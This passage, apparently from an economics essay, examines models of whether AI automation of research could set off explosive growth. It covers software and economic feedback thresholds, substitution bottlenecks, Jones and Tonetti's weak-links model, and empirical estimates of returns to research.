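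The loops also take different amounts of time. A software improvement can reach every existing chip as soon as engineers install it, but extra output has to be invested in factories and power stations before it adds any AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues concentrate on the software loop partly because they expect the larger economic loops to be slower. If software crosses the threshold alone, it will probably do so long before the rest of the economy has time to respond.

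In that case output might barely move at first. Suppose AI labour grows a millionfold while f_Y is 0.05. Output eventually rises by a factor of 1,000,000^0.05, or about 2, leaving aside any contribution from general research. That gain is large by ordinary standards but tiny next to the growth in AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues make a similar point by distinguishing narrow capability, which helps to improve algorithms, from broad capability, which is useful elsewhere. Only narrow capability has to feed back into research, so an explosion in software efficiency could leave the economy largely unchanged if broad capability depended on something else, such as data from practical work.

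The economic loop can also run at a smaller scale than the whole economy, since Y in the model of Cunningham and colleagues can stand for the revenue of a single AI company. Better models bring in more revenue, which buys more chips, which make the models better still. This can happen without any noticeable effect on GDP, and they consider it evident that it already does. But a company can buy as many chips as it likes at the going price only while it is a small customer. If every AI company expands in this way, chips become more expensive, and at some point the loop can continue only if output in the wider economy grows. Investors also currently pay for much of what the companies spend, so this spending partly reflects expected revenue and is weaker evidence of the loop's strength.

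Their version of the economic loop includes a route that the four-term condition omits. Companies also use computing to train models, and more training makes a model more capable even if its algorithms stay the same. Higher capability raises output, which funds more training. This loop involves no research, so in principle it could accelerate without new ideas. Its strength is the percentage by which a 1 percent rise in capability raises output, multiplied by the percentage by which a 1 percent rise in computing for training raises capability. There is little direct evidence on how much capability raises output, so for now the loop is mainly a reason to think that the four-term sum may be incomplete.

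### The same threshold across development cycles

Economists are not the only people to have arrived at a threshold of this form. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, treats AI development as a system that may be stable or unstable, in the way that an epidemic either dies out or spreads. An epidemic spreads if each infected person infects more than one other. Burtsev defines a "recursive reproduction number" for AI in the same spirit:

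R_AI = χ · a/σ

Here a is the percentage by which a 1 percent gain in AI capability could raise the productivity of later research. χ is the fraction of that increase that survives testing, integration and training and reaches the next system. The denominator σ is the percentage by which further progress slows when capability rises by 1 percent, leaving aside any help from AI. A small gain grows from one development cycle to the next if R_AI is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

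This is the software condition in other symbols. With the idea production function, σ is β. A 1 percent gain in software adds 1 percent to AI labour, which could speed up research by λ percent, so a is λ. If machines do a share f_S of the work, χ corresponds to f_S, and R_AI is f_S · λ/β, or f_S · r_S. The match is imperfect because χ measures how much of AI's potential contribution is realised, not how much of the work AI does. A laboratory can have a high χ with many people still involved if they check and adopt the AI's work efficiently.

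Both thresholds follow from comparing feedback with diminishing returns, so their agreement is not independent evidence that either is right. Burtsev notes that Cunningham and colleagues separately derived a closely related condition. Halperin is an author of both their paper and the network model. Burtsev's contribution is mainly about what happens near the threshold and after it.

In his model, a gain takes time τ to improve research. With an R_AI of 1.25 and a cycle of half a year, a small lead can grow by at most 25 percent per cycle, however many chips or researchers the laboratory has. At ordinary speeds the lead grows more slowly. If capability grows at 100 percent a year and σ is 1, the same lead grows by about 16 percent a year, compared with 25 percent if there were no delay. Progress close to the threshold is hard to distinguish from normal progress, so a laboratory could cross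 it without noticing. Fast progress is not proof of crossing it either, because more spending also speeds up progress.

Burtsev's σ can also change as capability rises. He assumes a limit to what a given approach to AI can achieve, and σ grows without bound as capability nears it. R_AI must then eventually fall below 1, so any explosion is temporary unless a new approach moves the limit. In the network model with constant β, by contrast, an economy above the threshold stays there. Cunningham and colleagues give an example of a similar limit on part of a system. Software that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can become at most twice as efficient, so AI that is good at this kind of improvement will produce a temporary spurt of growth.

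His simulations show how much a short period above the threshold can matter. He places artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence at valuable tasks, halfway to the limit, and superintelligence 80 percent of the way there. Without feedback, AGI arrives after 24 years and superintelligence after 96. In a scenario with weak feedback, R_AI, by his formula, exceeds 1 only between about 11 and 30 percent of the way to the limit, and by at most about 6 percent, yet AGI arrives after 13 years and superintelligence after 25. In a scenario where R_AI never reaches 1, superintelligence still arrives 22 years earlier than it would without feedback. With the strongest feedback, superintelligence follows AGI by less than half a year.

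Burtsev chose the strength of feedback to display different kinds of behaviour, and no data constrain it, so these scenarios are not forecasts. They do illustrate why the threshold of 1 matters less to people living through AI progress than it does in the mathematics, since feedback just below or just above 1 produces similar histories for a long time.

Burtsev's threshold leaves out the purchase of chips with economic output, which is part of the loop in the network model. In his basic equations, more computing speeds up progress but does not change R_AI, because the money for chips comes from outside the system. This suits a span of a few months, when a laboratory's stock of chips is roughly fixed, whereas the network model suits a span of decades, when the laboratory's purchases depend on what AI adds to the economy. A laboratory with an R_AI of 0.8 could therefore belong to an economy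 with an EC well above 1.

He also applies the eigenvalue rule to laboratories. Suppose that two laboratories each have an R_AI of 0.6 from their own work, and that each gains a further 0.5 from the other's discoveries. Neither can sustain acceleration alone, but the largest eigenvalue for the pair is 1.1, so together they can. In one of his scenarios, three such laboratories share improvements freely and go from AGI to superintelligence in under three years. Three more secretive laboratories, one of which starts exactly at the threshold, take about six years, even though they put in more effort and have a shorter development cycle. The numbers are again assumptions, but the mathematics of the network does imply that laboratories below the threshold can sustain acceleration by sharing enough improvements. If employees, published papers and shared tools carry improvements between companies,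 measuring feedback inside each company separately would understate the total.

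## Tasks and inputs that machines cannot replace

The thresholds so far come from Cobb-Douglas bundles, in which each task keeps the same weight however cheap it becomes. Even when AI labour outnumbers human labour a million to one, a 1 percent increase in AI labour still raises a sector's effective labour by f percent, where f is the automated share. That is hard to believe, because once a machine can do one step of a job at almost no cost, the steps that people still do limit output, and speeding up the automated step adds little.

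If the price of a task falls by 1 percent relative to the others, people buy θ percent more of it, where θ is the elasticity of substitution. At θ = 1, the Cobb-Douglas case, spending on the task stays the same. Below 1, spending on it falls, so a task that becomes very cheap also becomes a very small part of the economy.

### How the response to AI labour shrinks

Suppose a sector combines many equally important tasks into effective labour, E. AI labour, Z, performs a fraction f of the tasks, and human labour, L, performs the rest.

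1. AI labour spreads evenly over its tasks, so each gets Z/f. Each human task gets L/(1−f).
2. With an elasticity of θ between tasks, the bundle is E = [f · (Z/f)^((θ−1)/θ) + (1−f) · (L/(1−f))^((θ−1)/θ)]^(θ/(θ−1)).
3. A 1 percent rise in Z raises E by a percentage equal to AI's share of the sum in the square brackets, which is

1 / [1 + ((1−f)/f)^(1/θ) · (Z/L)^((1−θ)/θ)]

At θ = 1, the response is f regardless of the ratio Z/L. If θ is below 1, the denominator grows with Z/L, so the response falls towards zero as Z/L rises. When f and θ are both 0.5, the response is 1/(1 + Z/L). The table shows the response with half the tasks automated.

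| θ | Z/L = 1 | Z/L = 10 | Z/L = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.00002 |

With θ = 0.5, a tenfold rise in AI labour reduces the response from 0.5 to 0.09. The size of the drop depends a good deal on θ, since at 0.8 nearly three quarters of the response remains after the same rise.

However large Z becomes, E cannot exceed L · (1−f)^(−1/(1−θ)). With f and θ at 0.5, the ceiling is four times what the same people could do without AI. In the four-term explosion condition (EC), the response of E to Z replaces f in every term, so if each sector keeps a fixed share of human tasks, all four loop strengths shrink towards zero as AI labour accumulates. Such an economy can start with an EC above 1 and accelerate for a while, but the extra AI labour eventually brings EC below 1. A sector keeps its full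 loop strength only if AI does all of its tasks.

Even if some tasks can never be automated, output can grow a great deal before it reaches its ceiling. If AI does 95 percent of the tasks and everyone moves to the remaining 5 percent, effective labour can rise 72-fold at θ = 0.3 and 400-fold at θ = 0.5. Output rises by the same factor once capital has caught up, which is enough for 16 years of 30 percent annual growth in the first case and 23 years in the second. This is why Erdil and Besiroglu consider bottlenecks a fairly weak argument against explosive growth in their sense of the term, even if regulation or a taste for human-made goods keeps large parts of the economy unautomated. Bottlenecks are a much stronger argument against growth that accelerates forever.

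### How fast the remaining tasks must go

The automated share of tasks, f, can keep rising. Let κ be the percentage by which the share of tasks left to people falls for each 1 percent rise in AI labour per human worker. Once AI labour is abundant, E is close to its ceiling, L · (1−f)^(−1/(1−θ)), so each 1 percent rise in AI labour per worker raises effective labour per worker by κ/(1−θ) percent. This increase cannot exceed 1 percent, because in the limit AI does every task and E equals Z.

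If κ is at least 1−θ, effective labour eventually grows as fast as AI labour, and the sector has the same loop strength as if AI already did all the work. To meet this condition at θ = 0.5, each doubling of AI labour per worker must automate at least 29 percent of the tasks that people still do. At θ = 0.3, the figure is 38 percent.

κ/(1−θ) plays the role that f played in the Cobb-Douglas formula, so slower automation can be enough when the returns to research are high. With the illustrative returns used for the network model, the threshold was a little under 14 percent automation in every sector. At θ = 0.5 this becomes a κ of about 0.07, so each doubling of AI labour would have to automate about 5 percent of the remaining human tasks. The threshold is this low mostly because of the returns assumed for hardware research.

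These conditions compare the pace of automation with the growth of AI labour, not with calendar time, so if AI labour doubles faster and faster, automation has to speed up too. If machines instead take over a constant 2 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, then at θ = 0.5 effective labour per worker grows by at most 4 percent a year in the long run, even if AI labour grows a millionfold. Whether growth can explode therefore depends on what sets the pace of automation.

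### Weak links

Charles Jones, whose semi-endogenous growth theory is the starting point for these thresholds, bases his recent work on AI on the idea that tasks substitute poorly for one another. He calls the scarce tasks weak links. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones and Tonetti (2026) build a growth model from this idea in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* and fit it to American data.

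Jones and Tonetti set θ at 0.3. Most studies of how easily capital replaces labour find an elasticity below 1. A survey of this literature argues for 0.3, and two recent papers find 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these figures as upper bounds on θ, because firms that substitute capital for labour can also reassign tasks from people to machines, which raises the measured elasticity. They also cite the share of business income that goes to owners of computing equipment, which rose from 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, while computing power multiplied. If θ were above 1, the share should have risen. The evidence is good for the kinds of work computers have done so far, but it is a weak guide to how spending would shift if computers took over many new tasks at once.

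Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share s of all costs. Below θ = 1 the exponent (θ−1)/θ is negative, so an infinitely abundant task adds nothing to the sum in the bundle. The sum shrinks to 1−s of its old value, and output rises by the factor

(1/(1−s))^(θ/(1−θ))

Software is about 2 percent of GDP. For cognitive work, Jones and Tonetti take half of labour's two-thirds share, or a third of GDP.

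| Infinitely productive at | θ = 0.25 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | +0.7% | +2% | +6% |
| All cognitive work (33% of GDP) | +14% | +50% | +238% |

At θ = 0.3, unlimited software raises GDP by less than 1 percent and unlimited cognitive work raises it by 19 percent (the published figure is 18). Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a blog post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, reports that replacing cognitive labour that makes up half of all inputs raises GDP by 19 percent, which is what the formula gives at θ = 0.2.

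These gains look small partly because the formula holds the output of all other tasks constant, so the people who used to do the cognitive work contribute nothing afterwards. If they moved into the remaining human jobs and did them as well as the people already there, labour in those jobs would double, and the 19 percent gain would become nearly 50 percent at θ = 0.3, before any new investment. Retraining half of the workforce for jobs such as nursing and electrical work would take a long time, so the published figure is a reasonable guide to the first few years but too low for later ones.

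### A growth model with weak links

In the dynamic version, automation responds to economic conditions because firms automate a task as soon as a machine does it more cheaply than a person. Machines start with a large advantage at some tasks and almost none at others. Constant shares of output pay for research and new capital, so this is a lab-equipment model. Goods production and research use the same automated tasks. Machines and people can substitute perfectly for each other within a task, but the tasks are complements. A 1 percent larger stock of ideas makes machines e_K percent more productive at every task and people e_L percent more productive.

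Long-run growth depends on which tasks, if any, are left to people. If machines can eventually do everything, output becomes proportional to capital and growth explodes. If people always keep some fixed set of tasks, growth ends up at the slow rate at which people improve at them. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, in which activities whose productivity hardly grows absorb an ever larger share of spending. In the intermediate case, the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero without reaching it, and the outcome depends on a threshold similar to the earlier ones. Jones and Tonetti derive this threshold in four steps in an appendix.

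1. Let x be the automation rate, the fraction of the remaining human tasks that firms automate each year. When capital's share of income is constant, output per person grows at g_y = e_L · g_Q + x/(1−θ), where g_Q is the growth rate of ideas.
2. Automation speeds up when machines improve faster than people and when wages rise, so x = [(e_K − e_L) · g_Q + g_y]/µ. The parameter µ measures how steeply the machines' advantage falls off towards the last tasks.
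3. Capital's share settles at s* = 1/(µ(1−θ)). Substituting steps 2 and 3 into step 1 gives g_y = [e_L + e_K · s*/(1−s*)] · g_Q.
4. Since research runs on output, g_Q = r · (g_y + n), where n is population growth.

Combining the last two steps gives g_y = Φ · n/(1−Φ), with

Φ = r · [e_L + e_K · s*/(1−s*)]

This index of dynamic increasing returns, Φ, plays the same role as r/(1−α) in the simple lab-equipment model. Growth is steady when Φ is below 1 and explosive when it is above 1. For a given shape of the machines' advantage, a low θ lowers capital's long-run share through the term µ(1−θ), which weakens the feedback loop.

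### Two calibrations

No statistical agency measures how fast machines improve at the tasks they perform, so Jones and Tonetti estimate it indirectly. They asked OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI research tool, to list an industry's essential tasks and estimate what fraction of them machines performed in each decade. Its estimate of the automated share for American private business rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023, which implies that about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks were automated each year. Combining these estimates with data on productivity and income shares, they find that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. In the computer industry the gap was 9.5 points. They calculate that the private economy would have lost at least 87 percent of its later TFP growth if no more tasks had been automated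 after 1950.

Their first calibration assumes that AI continues this history. The second assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Both use θ = 0.3, r = 1/3 and population growth of 1 percent. The table shows the case in which the human share of tasks shrinks but never reaches zero, as published in March 2026.

| | Continuation of the past | The whole economy like the computer industry |
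|---|---|---|
| Machines improve faster than people by | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Φ | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Growth per person at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth per person later | 2.5% by 2075 | 9.6% by 2040 |
| Long run | steady, 19% a year | infinite income around 2060 |

In the first calibration, income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent above its old trend. For about 75 years, it makes almost no difference whether machines will eventually do all tasks, nearly all, or all but a few percent. In the second calibration, income becomes infinite unless some essential tasks always need people.

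Later versions changed the numbers but not the overall result. In the slides Jones showed at Stanford in May 2026, the gain over trend is 15 percent instead of 13, and growth in the fast scenario reaches 13 percent instead of 9.6. In February, Jones had shown a gain of 19 percent in a single scenario based on past automation.

The fast scenario takes about 40 years to reach its singularity. A one-equation shortcut of the same form as the earlier formula, T = 1/((Φ−1) · g₀), gives 23 years from a starting rate of 4.2 percent. Jones and Tonetti attribute the slowness to the remaining weak links. Part of the gap must also come from capital, which lags behind accelerating output and which the shortcut does not track separately.

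The slow scenario's position below the threshold is much less certain than its Φ of 0.95 suggests. The paper's list of parameters gives µ as 3.46, which implies a long-run capital share of 41 percent, while the text uses 36 percent. The neighbouring parameter in the list is 3.93, which would give 36 percent, so the two values have probably been swapped. If 3.46 were right, Φ would be 1.13 and the slow scenario would be explosive too. It would also be explosive with any long-run capital share above 38 percent (the actual share in 2023 was 42 percent) or any r above 0.35.

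The estimate of past automation matters at least as much. If the language model overstated the automation rate twofold, the measured gap between machines and people in private business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. The paper's shortcut for estimating Φ from the data, (0.5 + x/(1−θ))/3 with x in percent, then gives about 0.57 instead of roughly 1, and long-run growth per person of 1.3 percent instead of 19 percent.

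The prediction that growth will change slowly is more robust because it holds both above and below the threshold. If Φ is 1.13 and growth starts at 2 percent, the singularity is more than 350 years away under the one-equation shortcut.

### Objections to the weak-links model

Dominic Coey complains in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) that a growth economist could have written the model ten years ago. He accepts it as a way of measuring past automation but doubts that it will persuade anyone who expects AI to be different. He lists several features he would change.

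Coey points out that ideas in the model improve machines at every task in the same proportion, whereas firms would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where the rewards are highest. Jones agrees that fixing bottlenecks earns high returns. But firms had the same incentive throughout the twentieth century, so the measured automation rate already includes its effect. Coey's point would change the forecast only if AI made bottlenecks easier to fix than they used to be, as well as more rewarding.

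His second objection, which is harder to answer, is that the model has only one stock of ideas and so cannot represent AI that improves AI. Software and chips have their own feedback loops in the network model of Davidson and colleagues, whereas a calibration to the whole economy averages these loops with many slower ones.

Coey also doubts that the parameters of the idea production function will stay the same once AI helps scientists find and combine earlier work. Small changes in them would matter. If β fell from 3 to 2, r would rise from a third to a half, and Φ in the slow scenario would rise from 0.95 to 1.43. Under the one-equation shortcut, the singularity would still be more than a century away.

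Coey also proposes a third kind of worker, digital labour, which investment can expand. Machines in the model are already perfect substitutes for people at any task they can do, and Jones and Tonetti show that a new way of performing a task has the same effect as making the old way more productive. So digital workers would speed up growth only to the extent that they could do tasks that other machines do poorly. Coey grants that proposing extensions is far easier than building a model that includes them.

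The blogger Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, against 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario, and thinks the model would produce similar growth under his assumptions. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep caring for confused patients at night, rewiring old buildings and running kindergartens for several decades. Bayesian Investor expects machines to outperform people around 2030 at whichever of these tasks are needed for growth. He argues that AI became a general-purpose learner about a decade ago, too recently to show up in data that end between 2017 and 2023, and that robots now mainly need ordinary hardware engineering.

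If people did 19 percent of tasks in 2023 and machines take over 1.7 percent of the remainder each year, people will still do 14 percent in 2040. At the computer industry's rate of 4 percent, they will do about 10 percent. Bayesian Investor's forecast requires people to do almost none of the tasks that growth depends on by 2030. His main evidence is that AI systems complete ever longer tasks on benchmarks, and he claims without much support that the trend carries over to physical work. Jones's counterexample is the self-driving car, which is still spreading gradually more than twenty years after the robot-car races of 2005. That is one technology from before the recent advances, so it doesn't settle the matter, but it is relevant because driving is a physical task.

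Jones and Tonetti present their two calibrations as extremes and say that reality is probably a mixture of them. Bayesian Investor's forecast lies outside that range. Neither calibration allows a single general technology to automate most of the remaining tasks within a few years, but a record of gradual automation could not rule this out.

### Land and other fixed inputs

Bayesian Investor says that θ stops mattering once people are no longer the weak links. This is true only if output can buy more of whatever becomes scarce next, and he expects energy limits to slow growth after 2030. Conversable Economist makes a similar point about land and natural resources, which AI cannot create.

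With Cobb-Douglas bundles, a fixed input has a constant weight, and growth explodes if that weight is smaller than r. When θ is below 1, the input's share of income rises as everything else becomes abundant, so the weight of any essential fixed input eventually becomes large enough to stop an explosion. The formula for infinite automation shows how much output can grow before then. If, for illustration, land and natural resources earn 5 percent of income and everything else becomes infinitely plentiful, output rises by a factor of 3.6 at θ = 0.3, 20 at θ = 0.5 and 8,000 at θ = 0.75.

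That calculation holds technology constant. Better technology can also raise the output of each hectare or each tonne of copper. In the extreme case where land alone limits output and technology multiplies the land's yield, output is proportional to A. If output funds research, growth is then explosive only if r exceeds 1, compared with 0.6 in the lab-equipment model. At r = 0.32, growth would fade.

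Over long periods, θ for land is probably not very low, because people can build upwards, farm more intensively or change what they consume, much as firms reassign tasks to machines when labour is scarce. Sunlight is still plentiful, and an input limits growth only once it becomes scarce. Natural inputs are therefore a good reason to expect that growth will eventually stop accelerating, but only a weak reason to doubt that it will accelerate at all.

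### Does computing power limit AI research?

When a laboratory tries to improve its software on a fixed stock of chips, the fixed input is the computing power for experiments. If experiments account for half the cost of research, infinitely many AI researchers would multiply research input by at most 1.35 at θ = 0.3, 2 at θ = 0.5 and 16 at θ = 0.8. In the first two cases, a software explosion on fixed hardware would stop very soon after it started.

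In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this θ for leading AI companies. They collected data on research computing and research staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, then fitted two versions of a bundle like the one above. The first version counts all computing used for research, and it gave a θ above 1, meaning that computing and researchers are substitutes. The second counts only experiments close to the scale of the most advanced models, and each of these has needed far more computing as the models have grown. Fitted to the same data, this version gave a θ below 1, meaning that the two inputs are complements.

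The answer depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If a training method that works on a small model usually works on a large one, total computing is the better measure, and AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips by designing tests that use less computing. If improvements often fail at scale, the number of near-frontier runs is the better measure, and extra thinking cannot replace those runs. Only some methods transfer, so the true figure may lie between the two estimates. The sample is also very small, with four companies over ten years, and none of them ever had thousands of times more researchers per chip than its competitors. A software explosion would create such ratios, and an elasticity measured at ordinary ratios may not hold there.

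Better software also makes experiments cheaper. Suppose that a 1 percent improvement in software lets the same chips run e percent more useful experiments. With θ below 1, experiments eventually become the scarcer input, so research input grows only as fast as S^e, and the threshold for a software explosion changes from r_S > 1 to

e · r_S > 1

If e is 1, the bottleneck makes no difference to the threshold. With r_S = 1.25, e must be above 0.8 to cross it. A laboratory that doubles its efficiency can run twice as many experiments on models as capable as last year's, which suggests a high e. If it needs to experiment on models as large as its chips allow, it can run no more experiments than before, and e is close to zero.

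Unlike land or people, computing power can be increased by investing output. A shortage of it can stop the software loop within a single laboratory over a year or two, but over decades the economy can build more chips, and the stock of experiments then grows along with the number of AI researchers. If θ between experiments and AI researchers is low, an explosion would proceed only as fast as the economy could build factories and power stations.

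## Measuring the returns that enter the condition

The illustrative sum for the network model used returns to research of 5 for hardware and 0.32 for general research. Both values come from *Are ideas getting harder to find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which compared research effort with results for the whole US economy and for various industries, products and firms. A threshold calculated from these values can be no more reliable than the estimates themselves.

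### The whole economy and chips

Technology eventually grows at r times the rate of research input, so the simplest estimate of r is the growth rate of technology divided by that of research input. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) reports that US TFP grew by 1.41 percent a year between 1948 and 2014, and research input by 5.15 percent. These rates give an r of 0.27.

Bloom and colleagues use a variant of this method. They define research productivity as the growth rate of technology divided by the number of researchers. If λ is 1, the idea production function makes research productivity proportional to A^(−β), so β is the percentage by which research productivity falls when technology rises by 1 percent. Unlike the simple ratio, this method allows for growth that slows down or speeds up. For the US economy since 1930, it gives a β of 3.1, so r is 1/3.1, or 0.32.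 Erdil and colleagues calculate that the method's approximations bias β by a few percent in this case, though they advise against using it in other cases.

In *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019) measure technology with the official TFP series for private business. They add back the part of growth that the statisticians had credited to research spending, since that is the effect they want to measure. Figures for the 1930s and 1940s come from the economist Robert Gordon. Research input is national investment in intellectual property, a category wider than research and development, divided by the wage of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. A direct count of US researchers grows at about the same pace, and including researchers in other countries makes research productivity fall at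 least as fast, so a broader count would not raise r.

For chips, technology means the number of transistors on a chip, which has doubled about every two years, or grown 35 percent a year. Each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. An 18-fold rise between 1971 and 2014 is growth of 6.7 percent a year, so the number of transistors on a chip has grown about 5 times as fast as the number of researchers.

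The chip input series covers the research spending of more than 35 companies. For a conglomerate such as Toshiba, Bloom and colleagues multiply the research budget by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors. They also made estimates with and without the companies that build chip-making machines. Research outside the series must have helped too, for example in optics, materials or design software. If a third of the progress came from such sources, r for chip research would be about 3.3. Bloom and colleagues wanted to study the falling price of light in the same way but gave up because they could not build a research series that covered generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, which had all contributed.

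H also differs slightly from transistor density, because it is the computing capacity that a unit of output buys and so depends on prices as well. TFP in the semiconductor industry is arguably closer to H, and it gives a β of 0.3, which also makes r about 3.3. The high returns for hardware are therefore probably real, but 5 is at the upper end of the estimates.

The appendix repeats the calculations for many fields, but instead measures research input as spending divided by nominal GDP per person. The last column below is 1/β, which equals r if λ is 1.

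| Field | Period | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | 2.6 | 0.38 |
| Transistor density | 1971–2014 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Semiconductor industry TFP | 1975–2011 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| US farming, counting US research | 1970–2007 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| US farming, counting global research | 1980–2010 | 2.8 | 0.36 |
| Corn yields, two versions | 1969–2009 | 6.3 and 3.7 | 0.16 and 0.27 |
| Sales of listed firms | three decades | 1.0 | 1.0 |

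The two farming rows differ mostly in whose research they count, and this difference nearly halves r. For cotton, β is 1.6 in one version and −1.8 in the other. The negative value would mean that improvements to cotton were getting easier to find.

### What the aggregate data can separate

The ratio of growth rates gives r but not λ and β separately, and the timing of an explosion depends on both. To estimate them, Erdil and colleagues turned the idea production function into a random process, in which the same research effort can yield more or less progress. They then looked for the parameters that make the observed history most likely.

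With the US data, the best fit has λ = 1.33 and β = 5.42, so r is 0.245. The standard errors on λ and β are large, about 0.8 and 2.5, because technology and research input have both risen so steadily that their logarithms have a correlation of 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculate that 67 years of data therefore distinguish the two parameters about as well as three independent observations would. The ratio r = λ/β is easier to measure. When they refitted the model to 100 resampled versions of the data and kept the runs with a positive λ, r had a median of 0.25 and a standard error of 0.06.

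Six of the 100 runs produced a negative λ, which would mean that more research slows progress. A test could not reject the hypothesis that λ is zero (p = 0.13). If λ were zero, research input would have no effect on technology, r would be zero, and automating research would not affect growth. Erdil and colleagues conclude that the data give only weak evidence that this measure of research affects TFP at all, and that anyone who believes it does must have other reasons.

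The warning is fair, but a test with about three effective observations would often miss a real effect, so the result is not much evidence for λ = 0 either. Other evidence suggests that λ is positive. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, by Besiroglu and colleagues, lists earlier estimates based largely on patents, and every exponent on research effort is positive. The exponent lies between 0.10 and 0.48 for the United States and Germany, and between 0.20 and 0.85 for rich OECD countries, depending on the specification. Several estimates from American patent data fall between 0.12 and 0.34. Erdil and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis that finds fairly strong diminishing returns to extra research effort, which again points to a λ well below 1.

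Estimates of β from the same literature are much lower than 3.1. Most lie between 0 and 1, and some are negative. One international study in the list implies a β of −0.44, at which technology would explode even with a constant number of researchers. Besiroglu and colleagues settled on a λ of 0.4 and a β of 0.5, which give an r of 0.8, two and a half times the TFP figure.

The patent and TFP literatures measure different things, though. A patent count gives every idea equal weight and responds to changes in patent law, and a 1 percent larger stock of patents need not raise TFP by 1 percent. If it raised TFP by 0.4 percent, an r of 0.8 in patents would be an r of 0.32 in TFP. I would rely on the patent studies to judge whether research matters and on the TFP series to estimate the size of its effect.

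### Software

The best software data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program that volunteers have improved continuously since 2013. Erdil and colleagues measure its efficiency by how much less computing it needs to play equally well. They infer this from its rating, counting a gain of about 99 points as a doubling of speed. Research input is the number of tests a day that contributors run on the project's shared testing platform. With 255 observations and an input that rose and fell more independently of progress, they could estimate both λ, at 0.39, and β, at 0.48. Their estimate of r is 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15. Davidson and colleagues interpret this estimate as about 1, a little over one standard error higher.

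Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and its testing by 23 percent, so dividing the growth rates would have given 2.4 instead of 0.825. This ratio overstates r when a field is still far from its long-run path. A team of constant size, for example, keeps making progress for years with no growth in its input, so the ratio is infinite whatever the true returns. At an r of 0.825, testing that grows by 23 percent a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19 percent. The rest of Stockfish's progress was temporary or due to luck, including a large jump in 2020 when its developers added a small neural network.

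The chess result is statistically significant (p = 0.004), but Erdil and colleagues call it weaker than they would like. Contributors may run more tests when they have promising ideas, in which case the estimate would attribute to the tests progress that the ideas made possible. The input is tests, which use computing power, so the estimate is more informative about the returns to experiments than about the returns to researchers. An AI laboratory with a fixed stock of chips could add researchers much more easily than experiments.

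For four other kinds of software, they had only one observation each, the average speed of progress over a long period. They combined each observation with a deliberately vague starting assumption, under which r could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 37, and calculated how much the observation narrows that range. They measured research input by the number of people who published papers on the subject.

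| Field | Efficiency doubles every | Median r | 90% range | Ratio of growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | 1.66 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming (a type of optimisation) | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | 1.51 |

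All four medians are above 1, but they stay fairly close to the simple ratio, which was almost three times too high for chess. If the ratio were too high by the same factor for computer vision, r there would be about 0.5, and one observation per field is not enough to tell whether it is. Some of the observations are also rough. For example, the two-year doubling time for logic solvers combines a paper's statement that algorithms had improved at least as much as hardware with the usual doubling time for hardware.

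In 2025, Anson Ho, a co-author of the chess study, and Parker Whitfill estimated the returns for software at between 1.2 and 1.8. This range agrees with the medians for computer vision and reinforcement learning, and lies two or more standard errors above the chess estimate. The gap matters because a software explosion on fixed hardware requires r > 1, and the available estimates fall on both sides of 1.

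### What one unit of technology means

In the lab-equipment loop, dividing r by 1−α is correct only if the estimate of 0.32 is in TFP (Hicks-neutral) units. If it were in labour-augmenting units, which measure technology by how much it multiplies labour alone, the loop's strength would be 0.32 instead of 0.53.

The Bloom data are Hicks-neutral, so the division by 1−α is correct. The official series subtracts the contributions of both capital and labour from output growth, and the appendix mentions no later conversion. The 1.41 percent growth in the data also fits a Hicks-neutral measure. Conventional US productivity growth has averaged about 1.2 percent a year since 1948, and adding back the contribution of research brings it close to 1.41 percent. In labour-augmenting units, the figure would be about 2.3 percent.

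Jones seems to treat returns as labor-augmenting when he divides up postwar US growth. He applies returns of one third directly to output per person, so 1 percent population growth adds 0.3 points to its growth rate. With Hicks-neutral returns of 0.32, it would add 0.53 points, and less of the growth since 1950 would be transitional than he estimates.

TFP also rises for reasons other than new ideas. Jones separates out the gains from better allocation of talent and resources, which provide 0.3 of the 1.3 points of annual growth that remain after accounting for schooling and employment. Removing them leaves 1.0 point for ideas and lowers r from 0.32 to 0.25. Erdil and colleagues point out that TFP estimates depend on choices like this, and on how statisticians measure schooling, the capital share and real GDP. For China between 1978 and 2004, one dataset gives TFP growth of 3.6 percent a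 year and another gives roughly zero. The US figures are much less controversial, but r for another country could vary widely depending on the data used.

### Counting research in people or in money

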